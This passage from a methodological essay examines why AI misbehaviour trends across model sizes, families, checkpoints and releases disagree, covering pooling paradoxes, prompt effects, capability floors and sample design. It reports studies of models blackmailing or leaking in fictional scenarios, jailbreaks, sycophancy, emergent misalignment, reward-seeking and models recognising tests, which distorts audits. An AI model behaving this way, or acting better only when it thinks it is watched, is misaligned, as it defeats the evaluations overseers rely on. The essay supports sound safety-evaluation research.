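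Model family could play either role. If developers with better safety training also build more capable models, perhaps because they have more money and staff, family is a confounder and the researcher should hold it fixed. In the invented example, making every model one unit more capable without changing its family would then raise misbehaviour by 2 points, whereas the pooled line predicts a fall of 2.8 points. Pearl cites a theorem that rules out such a fall. The theorem is that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every group must make it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the groups' relative sizes.

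But capability may make better safety training possible, for instance because more capable models are better at grading the next model's behaviour. The recipe is then a mediator. In the example, each family misbehaves 16 points less than the one before it at equal capability. A three-unit rise in capability adds 6 points directly and removes 16 through better training, for a net fall of 10. Holding the recipe fixed would count only the 6-point rise, so the pooled data would be a better guide to capability's full effect.

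Pearl's general rule, the back-door criterion, is to hold a third variable fixed only if the cause doesn't affect it and it blocks every non-causal path between cause and outcome. Model family may well fail both conditions, because capability probably influences safety training to some extent and a developer's resources can change between models in the same family. Pearl notes that in some situations neither the combined nor the separate figures give the right answer.

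The choice of which models to release can also create a trend. Suppose developers release only models that are either very capable or very well behaved. All the less capable models on the market will then be very well behaved, while the very capable ones will vary in behaviour. Capability will seem to make behaviour worse, even if the two are unrelated across all the models developers train.

### Reasoning and truthfulness in 16 families

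Amin's study of truthfulness in 63 base models from 16 families shows how much a pooled trend can hide. For each step up in size within a family, Amin divides the change in truthfulness by the change in commonsense reasoning, then looks for the size at which this ratio turns from negative to positive.

| Family | Number of models | Size at which the ratio turns positive |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12 billion parameters |
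| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3 billion |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3 billion |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7 billion |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5 billion |
| Falcon | 3 | 7 billion |
| Phi | 4 | Positive at every size tested |
| Qwen3 | 5 | Positive at every size tested |

By these estimates, better reasoning at 3 billion parameters is associated with lower truthfulness in Pythia and Falcon but higher truthfulness in the other families. A single curve for all the families would misplace the turning point for most of them.

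The pooled correlation also has the wrong sign for several families. Amin reports a correlation (which the paper calls "coupling") of +0.68 between the two scores across all 63 models. But the correlation is about −0.98 or −0.99 within Pythia, BLOOM, Cerebras and GPT-Neo, and −0.43 within OPT. According to the table, these five families include 32 of the 63 models.

The evidence for any particular turning point is weaker than the evidence that families differ. Only two of the eight Pythia models are larger than 3.5 billion parameters, and the correlation across all eight is −0.99, so any rise at the end must be small. OPT's turning point is at about the size of its smallest model, so truthfulness and reasoning should rise together across nearly the whole family, but their correlation is negative.

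To check whether the positive relation among larger models is an artefact of pooling families, Amin subtracts each family's average scores. The correlation rises from +0.71 to +0.82, so differences between families were weakening it slightly. But the check includes only models for which the ratio was already clearly positive. These models were selected because the two scores rise together within their family, which makes a positive within-family correlation likely.

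The paper also states that if the relation is positive in most families, it will be positive when all the models are pooled. The three invented families are a counterexample, since each has a slope of +2 but the pooled slope is −2.8.

Amin also adjusts both scores by dividing them by the width of the network, the number of values it uses to represent each token. This turns the correlation positive in all five families where it was negative. But Amin acknowledges that dividing two scores by the same growing number can create a positive correlation by itself. Suppose truthfulness falls from 30 to 25 and reasoning rises from 40 to 60 in a model four times as wide. After the division, truthfulness goes from 30 to 6.25 and reasoning from 40 to 15, so both seem to fall.

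Amin attributes the absence of a turning point in Phi and Qwen3 to carefully chosen training data. If so, the choice of data can change whether a family's trend rises or falls, as well as its overall level. Amin concedes that the Qwen comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effects of other changes between generations.

### Blackmail, leaks and jailbreaks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report pooled and within-developer results for behaviours closer to the usual concerns of alignment. They measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning. They placed 40 models in fictional scenarios that gave the models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, and tested 41 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

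The table gives rank correlations between capability and safe behaviour. A value of +1 means that ranking the models by capability gives the same order as ranking them by safety, and −1 means that it gives the opposite order.

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
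| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average of the six | 30 | −0.14 | +0.26 |
| All models pooled | 40 or 41 | −0.16 | +0.34 |

The pooled correlations are close to the averages within developers, so pooling doesn't reverse the overall trend on either test. But the pooled figure of −0.16 is a poor estimate for all six developers, and it has the wrong sign for Anthropic and OpenAI. Qwen's more capable models resist jailbreaks better but are more likely to blackmail or leak, so the direction of the trend depends on the behaviour as well as the developer.

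The individual correlations are weak evidence because each is based on so few models. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in twelve. Nearly all of Anthropic's models scored close to the maximum for avoiding blackmail and leaks, so their ranking depends on small differences. The groups also contain several generations of models, so some of these trends may reflect mitigation between releases.

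Differences between developers are easier to see than any trend. Among three models with similar capability scores, OpenAI's o3-mini behaved safely in 99% of blackmail and leaking decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek V3 in 19%. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for about half the remaining variation in safety rankings on this test and two-thirds on jailbreaks. They caution that their capability score may not capture skills that matter when a model acts as an agent.

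Adding models also changed the pooled result. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks was −0.44 among the first 21 models and +0.07 among the 19 added later. A different mix of developers doesn't seem to be the reason, because when Wang and colleagues drew sets of models from the larger collection to match the original mix, the median correlation was only −0.17. But the uncertainty was large enough that the change could be due to chance.

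Model families can also have opposite trends in sycophancy. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares how five Qwen and three Llama models respond to different kinds of user pushback. As model size increases, the most effective kind of pushback changes in opposite directions in the two families. However, the three Llama models share a parent model, so they may differ less from one another than independently trained models of the same sizes would.

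### Evaluation awareness

Researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness increases with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a steady increase across four families, with only minor differences between them. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, objects that the earlier work typically tested only one or two sizes per family. Testing a family at one size can't show how awareness changes with size within that family, so a trend based mostly on such families mostly reflects differences between families.

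Manek tested eleven models from three families in two ways. The first used a probe, a simple calculation on the network's internal values, to separate descriptions of tests from descriptions of real use. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second asked the model which kind of description it was given.

Manek publishes the figures for every model, so all the slopes can be calculated. The table shows the change per tenfold increase in parameters.

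| Slope | Probe score | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (6 sizes) | −0.01 | +4.8 points |
| Gemma 2 (3 sizes) | −0.15 | −23.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 (2 sizes) | −0.38 | +1.5 points |
| Within-family | −0.05 | −1.5 points |
| Between-family | −0.18 | +17.7 points |
| Pooled | −0.07 | +1.4 points |

For the probe, all the slopes are negative, so pooling makes the decline slightly steeper but doesn't reverse it. Accuracy falls with size within families but rises with size when the families are pooled. Only 15% of the variation in size lies between families, but the between-family slope is steep enough to outweigh the within-family decline. The Gemma models are larger on average than the Llama models and also more accurate, at 63% against 51%.

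The reversal is arithmetically real, but it is little evidence about evaluation awareness. A slope of 1 or 2 points is tiny compared with the differences between individual models, and the negative within-family slope comes entirely from Gemma. The smallest Llama model also gave usable answers to only 60% of the questions. The probe results are better evidence that evaluation awareness doesn't always increase with model size, though the Qwen probe scores rise and fall without a steady trend.

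### When size and family overlap

In some collections of models, a researcher can't separate size from family. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 (p = 0.012).

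Much of the correlation depends on the largest models. Of the open models, only DeepSeek V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed emergent misalignment in both training runs. The two DeepSeek models in the study are the same size, so there is no size trend within that family. They affect the pooled slope only through comparison with other families, and in that comparison any peculiarity of DeepSeek's training recipe would look like an effect of size. The Qwen3 family gives some evidence of an effect of size, since its 30-billion-parameter base model showed emergent misalignment in only one of two runs.

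Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier study of models from 1 to 32 billion parameters in which larger models seemed less misaligned, with a correlation of 0.63 in that direction (p = 0.07). They suggest that the effect is rare in small models and becomes consistent only above about 200 billion parameters.

Whether the within-model and cross-model trends disagree depends on which of these two collections is used. In one DeepSeek V3.1 run, misalignment stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 fine-tuning steps and then rose sharply. This rise matches the upward trend across the larger collection of models and conflicts with the downward trend across the smaller one.

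Pooling can also weaken a trend without reversing it. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting rather than alignment, finds that more capable models make worse forecasts on certain questions. The correlation was −0.51 across 28 models and −0.80 among ten OpenAI models. Adjusting for developer strengthened the 28-model correlation to −0.76. The correlation was −0.68 among the most capable models from each of 16 release lines, so the between-family and within-family trends agree.

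The paper argues that training methods stay roughly constant within each developer's line of models, so that only capability varies. This is hard to accept for the OpenAI models, whose scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index run from 114 to 150, because they almost certainly span several generations of training methods. Adjusting for developer removes constant differences between companies but not changes in training between releases, so the adjusted trend is still a trend across releases rather than within a model family.

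### Reversals that pooling can't explain

Pooling different families can't explain a reversal inside one family trained with one recipe. A single family has no between-family variation, so *w* is 0 and the pooled slope equals the family slope. The late decline of the largest Pythia model on the copying task therefore needs another explanation, such as an interaction between size and training.

Qwen3 is a less clear case because its developer trained the small and large models differently, so the family could be a mixture of two groups. But this mixture alone can't explain why error-incoherence falls with size on easy questions and not on hard ones, since the same models answered both. Pooling also can't explain the rise in reward-seeking across o3's checkpoints, because they all come from one model. The release trends that seem to contradict this rise do mix several training recipes, though.

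## When prompts, settings and evaluation awareness create the disagreement

The remaining explanation is elicitation, meaning the prompt, settings and test situation a researcher uses to bring out a behaviour. Two studies of the same models can find opposite trends because the researchers asked the questions differently. Even a single study can mislead if its prompt works well on some models and badly on others.

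### Prompts that reverse a trend

Negation was an early example of a skill that seemed to get worse in larger models. A typical question in NeQA, a task in the inverse-scaling contest, asks what a child does not want, with the options "love" and "marriage".

*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) tested four model families on 100 of these questions, using three kinds of prompt. On the bare question, accuracy fell as model size increased in three of the four families. When the prompt included solved examples that spelled out the reasoning, accuracy rose with size in all four. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, accuracy fell with size on the bare question, followed a U shape when the prompt included a hint, and rose with the solved examples.

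Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting the task into two skills. Knowing the answer to the plain question improves steadily with size. Noticing the "not" hardly improves at all until some size, and then improves quickly. Let *q* be the chance that a model gets the plain question right and *u* the chance that it notices the negation. If it answers the plain question whenever it misses the negation, its accuracy on the negated question is

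*uq* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *q*).

When *u* is 0, this equals 1 − *q*, so everything the model learns about the plain question lowers its score. The table uses invented figures to show how the three shapes arise, with the share of negations noticed in brackets.

| Model | Plain question | Bare prompt | With a hint | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 60% | 40% (0%) | 40% (0%) | 52% (60%) |
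| Second | 70% | 30% (0%) | 30% (0%) | 62% (80%) |
| Third | 80% | 20% (0%) | 50% (50%) | 74% (90%) |
| Largest | 90% | 18% (10%) | 82% (90%) | 90% (100%) |

A better prompt or further training makes the jump happen at a smaller model size. A later GPT-3 series with more training showed a U shape even with the bare question. The falling trend is real, but it may look unusually clean because Zhang and colleagues chose questions whose plain versions larger models clearly answered better. Even so, a researcher could easily find opposite trends in a single family by testing finished models with the bare question and one model's checkpoints with solved examples.

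Limits on answer length can have a similar effect. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems and picked out 115 on which small models outperformed large ones. Hakim then asked three small and four large models for brief answers to those problems, with a limit of 50 words in mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points and the small models' fell by 3. On the science problems, a 27-point lead for the small models became a 16-point lead for the large ones. The ranking also reversed in mathematics, but the limit didn't help on reading comprehension.

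The two reversals rest on only 24 problems, which Hakim selected because large models did badly on them with the original prompt. Almost any new prompt might have brought the large models back towards their usual level, which is higher than the small models'. The small models barely got worse, though, so the length limit probably contributed to the reversals.

Prompting can also affect comparisons between releases. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 correctly rejected 20% of invalid counterfactual claims, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%. GPT-5.2 mostly hedged, answering "conditional" 92% of the time. It hedged less when a second model sent back any answer that didn't follow from GPT-5.2's reasoning. But those retries also included an instruction to be highly sceptical, which alone could have made GPT-5.2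 reject more claims.

### The capability floor

A model below the capability floor may look well behaved only because it lacks the skill to misbehave. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* tests for sycophancy by adding a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, presented as the user's own calculation, and counting how often the model repeats it. On the 100 problems with the longest solutions, GPT-3.5 never repeated the wrong answer, while GPT-5.1 did so 8% of the time. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 repeated it 24 to 32% of the time. According to the paper, GPT-3.5 couldn't come up with plausible reasoning that led to the wrong answer on the hard problems.

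The table lists the GPT-3.5 figures separately for each set-up. In some runs, a second model judged the answers and sent back those it found faulty.

| Problems | Set-up | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Told to put its own result above the hint | 0% | 8% |
| Hard | Judge checks each answer | 0% | 3–4% |
| Easier | Judge checks each answer | 24–32% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Easier | Told to put its own result above the hint | – | 11.4% |
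| Easier | Immediate answer | 68% | – |
| Easier | Step-by-step reasoning | 87% | – |

The two rows with a judge make the fairest comparison. Between these two releases, sycophancy rises on hard problems and falls on easier ones. Even this result is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists a 0% rate for GPT-3.5 with a judge on the easier problems.

The paper's explanation also doesn't fit its own examples very well. In GPT-5.1's eight failures on the hard problems, it typically worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and gave the hinted answer anyway. That takes no special skill, so GPT-3.5 could have done the same. Skill probably matters more when a judge requires reasoning that supports the answer.

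The general problem is still real. Write the measured rate as

*r* = *a* × *p*,

where *a* is the share of tests in which the model is able to carry out the behaviour and *p* is how often it does so when it can. Suppose the smallest model in a family has *a* = 5% and *p* = 80%, and the largest has *a* = 90% and *p* = 30%. The measured rate rises from 4% to 27%, although the inclination has fallen by more than half. If further training then takes the largest model to *a* = 92% and *p* = 20%, its measured rate falls to about 18%. The family trend and the checkpoint trend have opposite signs, but inclination falls in both.

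When the smallest models in a family can barely perform a behavior, ability can increase many times over from one size to the next. Changes in inclination are rarely large enough to outweigh this, so a trend across the family that starts with such models mostly measures ability. Late checkpoints of a large model are less affected because the model has usually had the necessary skill for some time.

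### Settings that change the kind of behaviour

Turning reasoning on can change what a behaviour consists of, although researchers often treat reasoning as a matter of degree. When GPT-5.1 reasons its way to the right answer and then repeats the user's wrong one, its written reasoning contradicts its answer. A model that answers immediately has no written reasoning to contradict. It may repeat the user's wrong answer because it never worked out the right one, but the test scores both failures as sycophancy.

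Surprisingly, sycophancy on the easier problems rose from 68% to 87% in GPT-3.5 and from 44% to 54.5% in GPT-4o when the models were prompted to reason step by step instead of answering immediately. The step-by-step prompt also included instructions to be rigorous and check premises, so reasoning wasn't the only change. Claude models had a high rate of specification gaming with reasoning switched off, which is another reason to treat "off" as a separate condition rather than the lowest point on a scale.

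Companies don't disclose how their reasoning budgets work, so a "high" setting may produce more reasoning in one release than in the next, or a different kind of reasoning. A researcher can count the tokens each model used, but sorting attempts by that count brings back the problem with natural reasoning length.

Results can also depend on the chat template, the set of markers that shows a model where each turn in a conversation begins. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* tested an open 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model with three templates and found a much stronger internal sign of evaluation awareness with the default one. This complicates comparisons across training because a base model hasn't yet learned a chat template. The researcher must either change the format partway through or give the early checkpoints a template they weren't trained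 on.

### Which models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can distort a trend if models behave better when they detect a test. The distortion differs between within-model and cross-model trends if awareness grows faster in one than in the other.

The claim that evaluation awareness grows predictably with size comes from 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers picked the layer whose activity best separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Larger models usually have more layers, so chance alone would raise their scores a little. The researchers also left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, because earlier work suggested that they had seen benchmark questions in training. Manek later looked for signs that Qwen had memorised the questions in this test and found none, so the case for leaving them out is fairly weak.

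These measurements may also partly reflect the format of the prompts. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat. The probe classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. Training it on a mix of formats cut that to 7.2%. Probes meant to detect tests may therefore often be detecting format, though the study covers only one model and its training data differ from those used to find the size trend.

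The clues that models use to recognize a test seem to change with model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models whether a prompt was a test and why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In the two largest models, with about 12 to 14 billion parameters, about 60% did, and about 35% concerned the purpose of the prompt or a benchmark the model remembered.

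The models gave these reasons, which may not be the real ones. But editing the prompts to remove such clues had roughly the expected effect, changing the verdict from "test" to "real use" on 59.5% of prompts for the smaller Phi-3 model and 48% for the larger. In Gemma 3, the edits worked best on the middle-sized model. Making a test look more natural could therefore lead small models to classify it as real use while large ones still classify it as a test, which would create a trend with model size or hide one.

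Awareness can also grow within one model, as it did over the o3 run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a smaller increase across the training stages of Olmo 3. The base models already represented test prompts differently from ordinary ones, and the difference became clearer after fine-tuning on example answers. The share of answers with at least a weak sign of awareness rose from 0.9% in the 32-billion-parameter base model to 6.1% in the final reasoning model.

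The internal signal poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 in every model. A researcher who tracks only models' outputs could therefore find a different trend from one who tracks their internal activity.

### How much of the release trend could awareness explain?

Awareness is an obvious objection to the improvement in audits of Claude models. Let *e* be the share of audits that a model recognises, *m*ₐ its rate of misbehaviour in those audits, and *m*ᵤ its rate in the others. The audits measure

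*r* = *e* × *m*ₐ + (1 − *e*) × *m*ᵤ.

Suppose the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 20% to 5% between two releases. Even if models never misbehave when they recognise an audit, awareness could explain the whole fall only if *e*, the share of audits they recognise, rose from, say, 10% to about 78%. A smaller increase could still explain part of it.

Anthropic tried to reduce evaluation awareness directly. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a report on the model's abilities and safety), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often said that it was being tested, and did so more as its training continued. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training material that it suspected of making this worse. It had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts that resembled its tests for extreme misbehaviour, but did not do so for Opus 4.5. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often, but the rate rose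 during training and ended at about Sonnet 4.5's level.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes the outcome more favourably. He says that Anthropic removed a dataset that had caused a lot of evaluation awareness, and that Opus 4.5 ended up much less aware and much less misaligned. The two accounts are compatible if "less aware" means that awareness influenced the model less, not that the model mentioned tests less often.

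Anthropic estimated how much evaluation awareness affected behaviour by suppressing the internal activity associated with being tested. In Sonnet 4.5, this moderately increased misbehaviour. In Opus 4.5, the increase was slight and appeared in only a few settings, and suppressing random features sometimes had a similar effect. Anthropic concluded that awareness affected Opus 4.5 less, but the comparison is rough because it had changed both the method and the tests.

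Leike's view that awareness plays a minor role is fairly convincing for the step from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, because stated awareness hardly changed between the two and so can't explain much of the improvement. His view is less convincing for the earlier step to Sonnet 4.5, because suppressing awareness had a larger effect on that model and its training had included prompts similar to some of the tests. Suppression may also miss part of a model's awareness, in which case these experiments underestimate the effect of awareness.

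The near-disappearance of blackmail from Sonnet 4.5 onwards is especially hard to interpret. Anthropic said it didn't publish full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because that model, like Sonnet 4.5, often recognised them as tests, and it didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). However, suppressing awareness of being tested in Opus 4.5 increased blackmail only slightly.

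Newer models may be more aware of being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Opus 4.8 also mentioned tests more often than other recent Claude models, but that an automated audit gave the opposite result, which Anthropic believes is wrong. Leike declines to speak for other companies' models, so it is unclear how much test awareness affects the similar improvements at OpenAI and Google.

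### What matched elicitation requires

Elicitation is matched when every model or checkpoint in a comparison has an equally good opportunity to show the behaviour. At a minimum, the researcher has to use the same tasks and scoring throughout, and record each model's reasoning setting and how much it actually reasoned. The researcher also has to check whether each model can carry out the behaviour, for example by telling it outright to do so, and measure how often it recognises that it is being tested.

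Giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the prompt can test different things in different models. The bare negation question tested whether GPT-3 models responded to the negating word, but in models that already did so, it tested something closer to knowledge. Asking for a long answer may help a small model but lead a large one into mistakes. An early checkpoint may be unable to follow an instruction that a finished product follows easily.

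One alternative is to put equal effort into finding a prompt for each model. A researcher could try the same 20 prompts on every model, choose the most effective prompt for each model using half of the questions, and report results on the other half. This estimates how far each model can be pushed into a behaviour. Estimating how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use instead requires prompts that resemble what users write.

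The researcher should also report the slope for each prompt, since an average across prompts can hide a change of sign. For GPT-3 and negation, the researcher would report one falling trend, one U-shaped trend and one rising trend for the same models.

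## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

A researcher can test each of the four explanations by removing its supposed cause and checking whether the two trends still disagree.

| Explanation | What to change | Result if it is right | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different recipes | Train every model with one recipe | The disagreement disappears | It persists within one recipe |
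| Pooling | Give each family its own baseline | The disagreement disappears | It persists inside single families |
| Elicitation | Match prompts, settings and reasoning budgets | The disagreement disappears | It persists under matched conditions |
| Interaction | Make all three changes together | The disagreement remains in part of the grid | It disappears, or is the same everywhere |

Opposite trends that remain after all three changes can occur without an interaction between model size and training. For example, larger models might misbehave less, while further training increases misbehavior by the same amount at every size. The trends would then disagree at every size. With an interaction, the effect of training changes with model size, so the trends can disagree among large models and agree among small ones.

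Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found an interaction of this kind, though in prediction loss rather than an alignment behaviour. They trained models on general text mixed with a small specialised collection that was repeated several times. A model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes through the collection than with 8, but models with 80 million and 520 million parameters did better with 8. At the largest size, 8 passes did better in all 12 pairs of runs they compared.

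Differences between model families or prompts can't explain that reversal. Mid-run checkpoints can't explain it either, because every figure comes from a finished run with its own learning-rate schedule. But runs with more passes also trained for longer and on more general text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the researcher runs the same tests on every combination of model size, training checkpoint and reasoning budget. Five sizes, six checkpoints and three budgets give 90 combinations, or cells, for one model family. The Pythia grid crossed only size and checkpoint.

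Let *n* and *d* again be the logarithms of model size and training tokens, and let *h* be the logarithm of the reasoning budget, each in standard deviations from its mean. (Answers with reasoning switched off need a separate term, since zero has no logarithm.) The regression for the rate *r* of a behaviour is

ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) = family baseline + *b*₁*n* + *b*₂*d* + *b*₃*h* + *b*₄*nd* + *b*₅*nh* + *b*₆*dh*.

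| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Family baseline | How common the behaviour is in that family at average size, training and budget |
| *b*₁ | Slope across sizes, at average training and budget |
| *b*₂ | Slope over training, at average size and budget |
| *b*₃ | Slope over reasoning budgets, at average size and training |
| *b*₄ | How much the slope over training changes as size increases |
| *b*₅ | How much the slope over budgets changes as size increases |
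| *b*₆ | How much the slope over budgets changes as training continues |

The slope over training for a given model is *b*₂ + *b*₄*n* + *b*₆*h*, and the slope across sizes at a given stage is *b*₁ + *b*₄*d* + *b*₅*h*. Suppose that *b*₁ = −0.3, *b*₂ = 0.1 and *b*₄ = 0.2, and that the budget is average. For a large model (*n* = 1), misbehaviour rises over training with a slope of +0.3. Late in training (*d* = 1), misbehaviour falls with size with a slope of −0.1, so the two trends disagree. For a small model (*n* = −1), the slope over training is also −0.1, so the two trends agree.

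To check for pooling, the researcher fits the equation with and without the family baselines and sees whether *b*₁ changes sign. With the baselines included, *b*₁ is an average of the slopes within families, as in the pooled-slope identity, so families can still have opposite slopes that the average doesn't show. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of a Qwen3 model with 92 of a Gemma 3 model, and found that alignment in the same category could shift by different amounts, or in different directions, in the two families. A careful analysis would therefore also fit separate slopes for each family, which requires several model sizes per family.

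Recipes and prompts need their own terms. Let *z* be 1 for models with a certain kind of safety training and 0 for models without it. Its coefficient measures how far the training shifts the behaviour overall, while the coefficients on *zn* and *zd* measure how far it changes the slopes. If newer releases get more safety training, an overall shift is enough to create a falling release trend. If every model gets the same safety training, it can affect a trend only if it works better at some sizes or stages than at others. Matched elicitation also needs a term for each prompt and for its products with *n*, *d* and *h*.

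### Choosing the cells

Some grids can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. Developers often use a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, so a model twice as large is trained on twice as much text. If a researcher tests only the finished models, *n* and *d* rise together, and the researcher can estimate only the sum of *b*₁ and *b*₂. In the example above, −0.3 and +0.1 would appear as a single slope of −0.2.

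In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,900 small models to study this problem. Designs that broke the link between model size and amount of data predicted the loss of unseen models better in 97.3% of comparisons. By their criterion, 13 of 24 published scaling studies had too little variety in tokens per parameter, although most of the 13 missed the threshold by less than a factor of four. They also show that adding an interaction term makes the problem worse.

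The most informative cells are in the corners of the grid, where a small model has trained for very long or a large one only briefly. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the standard formula for loss, which adds separate terms for size and data, to a grid of several hundred runs. The formula was accurate in the middle of the grid, but its errors grew to several per cent in the corners. Letting size and data interact cut the average error in predicting larger models from 1.48% to 0.47%. The interaction never reverses a trend, since more size or more data always lowers the predicted loss, but a study that stays near the middle of the grid could easily miss an interaction like this.

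Using checkpoints as cells saves compute, but the falling learning rate distorts the comparison. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) explains that a checkpoint from partway through a run performs worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that point. The researcher can train a separate run for each cell, which takes more compute, or keep the learning rate constant so that all the checkpoints are comparable.

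A half-trained base model can't make much use of a reasoning budget. The researcher could take checkpoints from reinforcement learning instead, or give every pretraining checkpoint the same short fine-tuning. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on capabilities, varying model size, training tokens and the number of attempts at each question. They used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

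With a fixed amount of compute for answering, small models trained for a very long time did best because they could make more attempts. Their advantage shrank after fine-tuning but remained. Roberts and colleagues connect the weaker result to evidence that such models are harder to fine-tune, so the same fine-tuning may affect some cells more than others.

Schreiber and Goldstein's study of emergent misalignment comes fairly close to a crossed design for an alignment behaviour, with a checkpoint every five steps and two runs of each model. Its main gap is that model size and family overlap.

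### How many samples each cell needs

Suppose a behaviour occurs 20% of the time in one cell and 25% in another. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% significance level. The usual formula gives

samples per cell = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket is the combined variance of single answers in the two cells. Because the difference is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many samples. At 1,090 samples per cell, the 90-cell grid needs about 98,000 in total.

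Interactions are harder to detect because they are differences between differences. Suppose further training leaves a small model at 20% but raises a large one from 20% to 25%. Four cells contribute noise, and the same calculation gives about 2,100 samples per cell. A regression over the whole grid needs fewer samples per cell because every cell helps estimate each coefficient. But a claim about one corner of the grid still depends mostly on the few cells in that corner.

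The formula also treats the samples as independent. Ten answers to each of 109 questions make 1,090 samples, but if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, those samples give only as much precision as about 295 independent ones. Using more questions is usually better than collecting more answers to each. Giving every model the same questions also helps, because differences in question difficulty then partly cancel when the models are compared.

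### Why more samples don't replace more training runs

Even a very precise measurement of one model doesn't show what training a second model with the same recipe would produce. Developers start each run from random parameter values and usually shuffle the data, so a different random seed can lead to a different model.

Suppose that repeated runs of one recipe differ in their rate of misbehaviour by a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With one run per cell, the difference between two cells has a standard error of at least 5.7 points, however many samples the researcher collects, which is larger than the 5-point difference in question. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 11 runs per cell with 1,090 samples each, and still about 10 with unlimited samples.

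The same problem reduces the effective sample size of the 90-cell grid, which contains only five training runs. All 18 cells from one run share that run's quirks. A quirk that raises misbehaviour equally throughout training affects the slope across sizes but not the slope across checkpoints. A study can therefore find a clear within-model trend and an uncertain family trend because it has many checkpoints and few models. The regression should include a random term for each run so that its intervals account for these shared quirks.

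Quirks can also affect the timing of a change. In Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 in one and step 12 in the other. A researcher who tested only step 20 would have reached opposite conclusions from the two runs. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model became significantly misaligned in one run but not in the other, although each result rests on 720 scored answers.

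Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained very small models on counting and addition with hundreds of seeds, then tested them on longer problems than they had seen in training. With some seeds, accuracy rose smoothly with model size, and with others it jumped. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't. In the counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of size because fewer runs succeeded, although accuracy among the successful runs kept rising.

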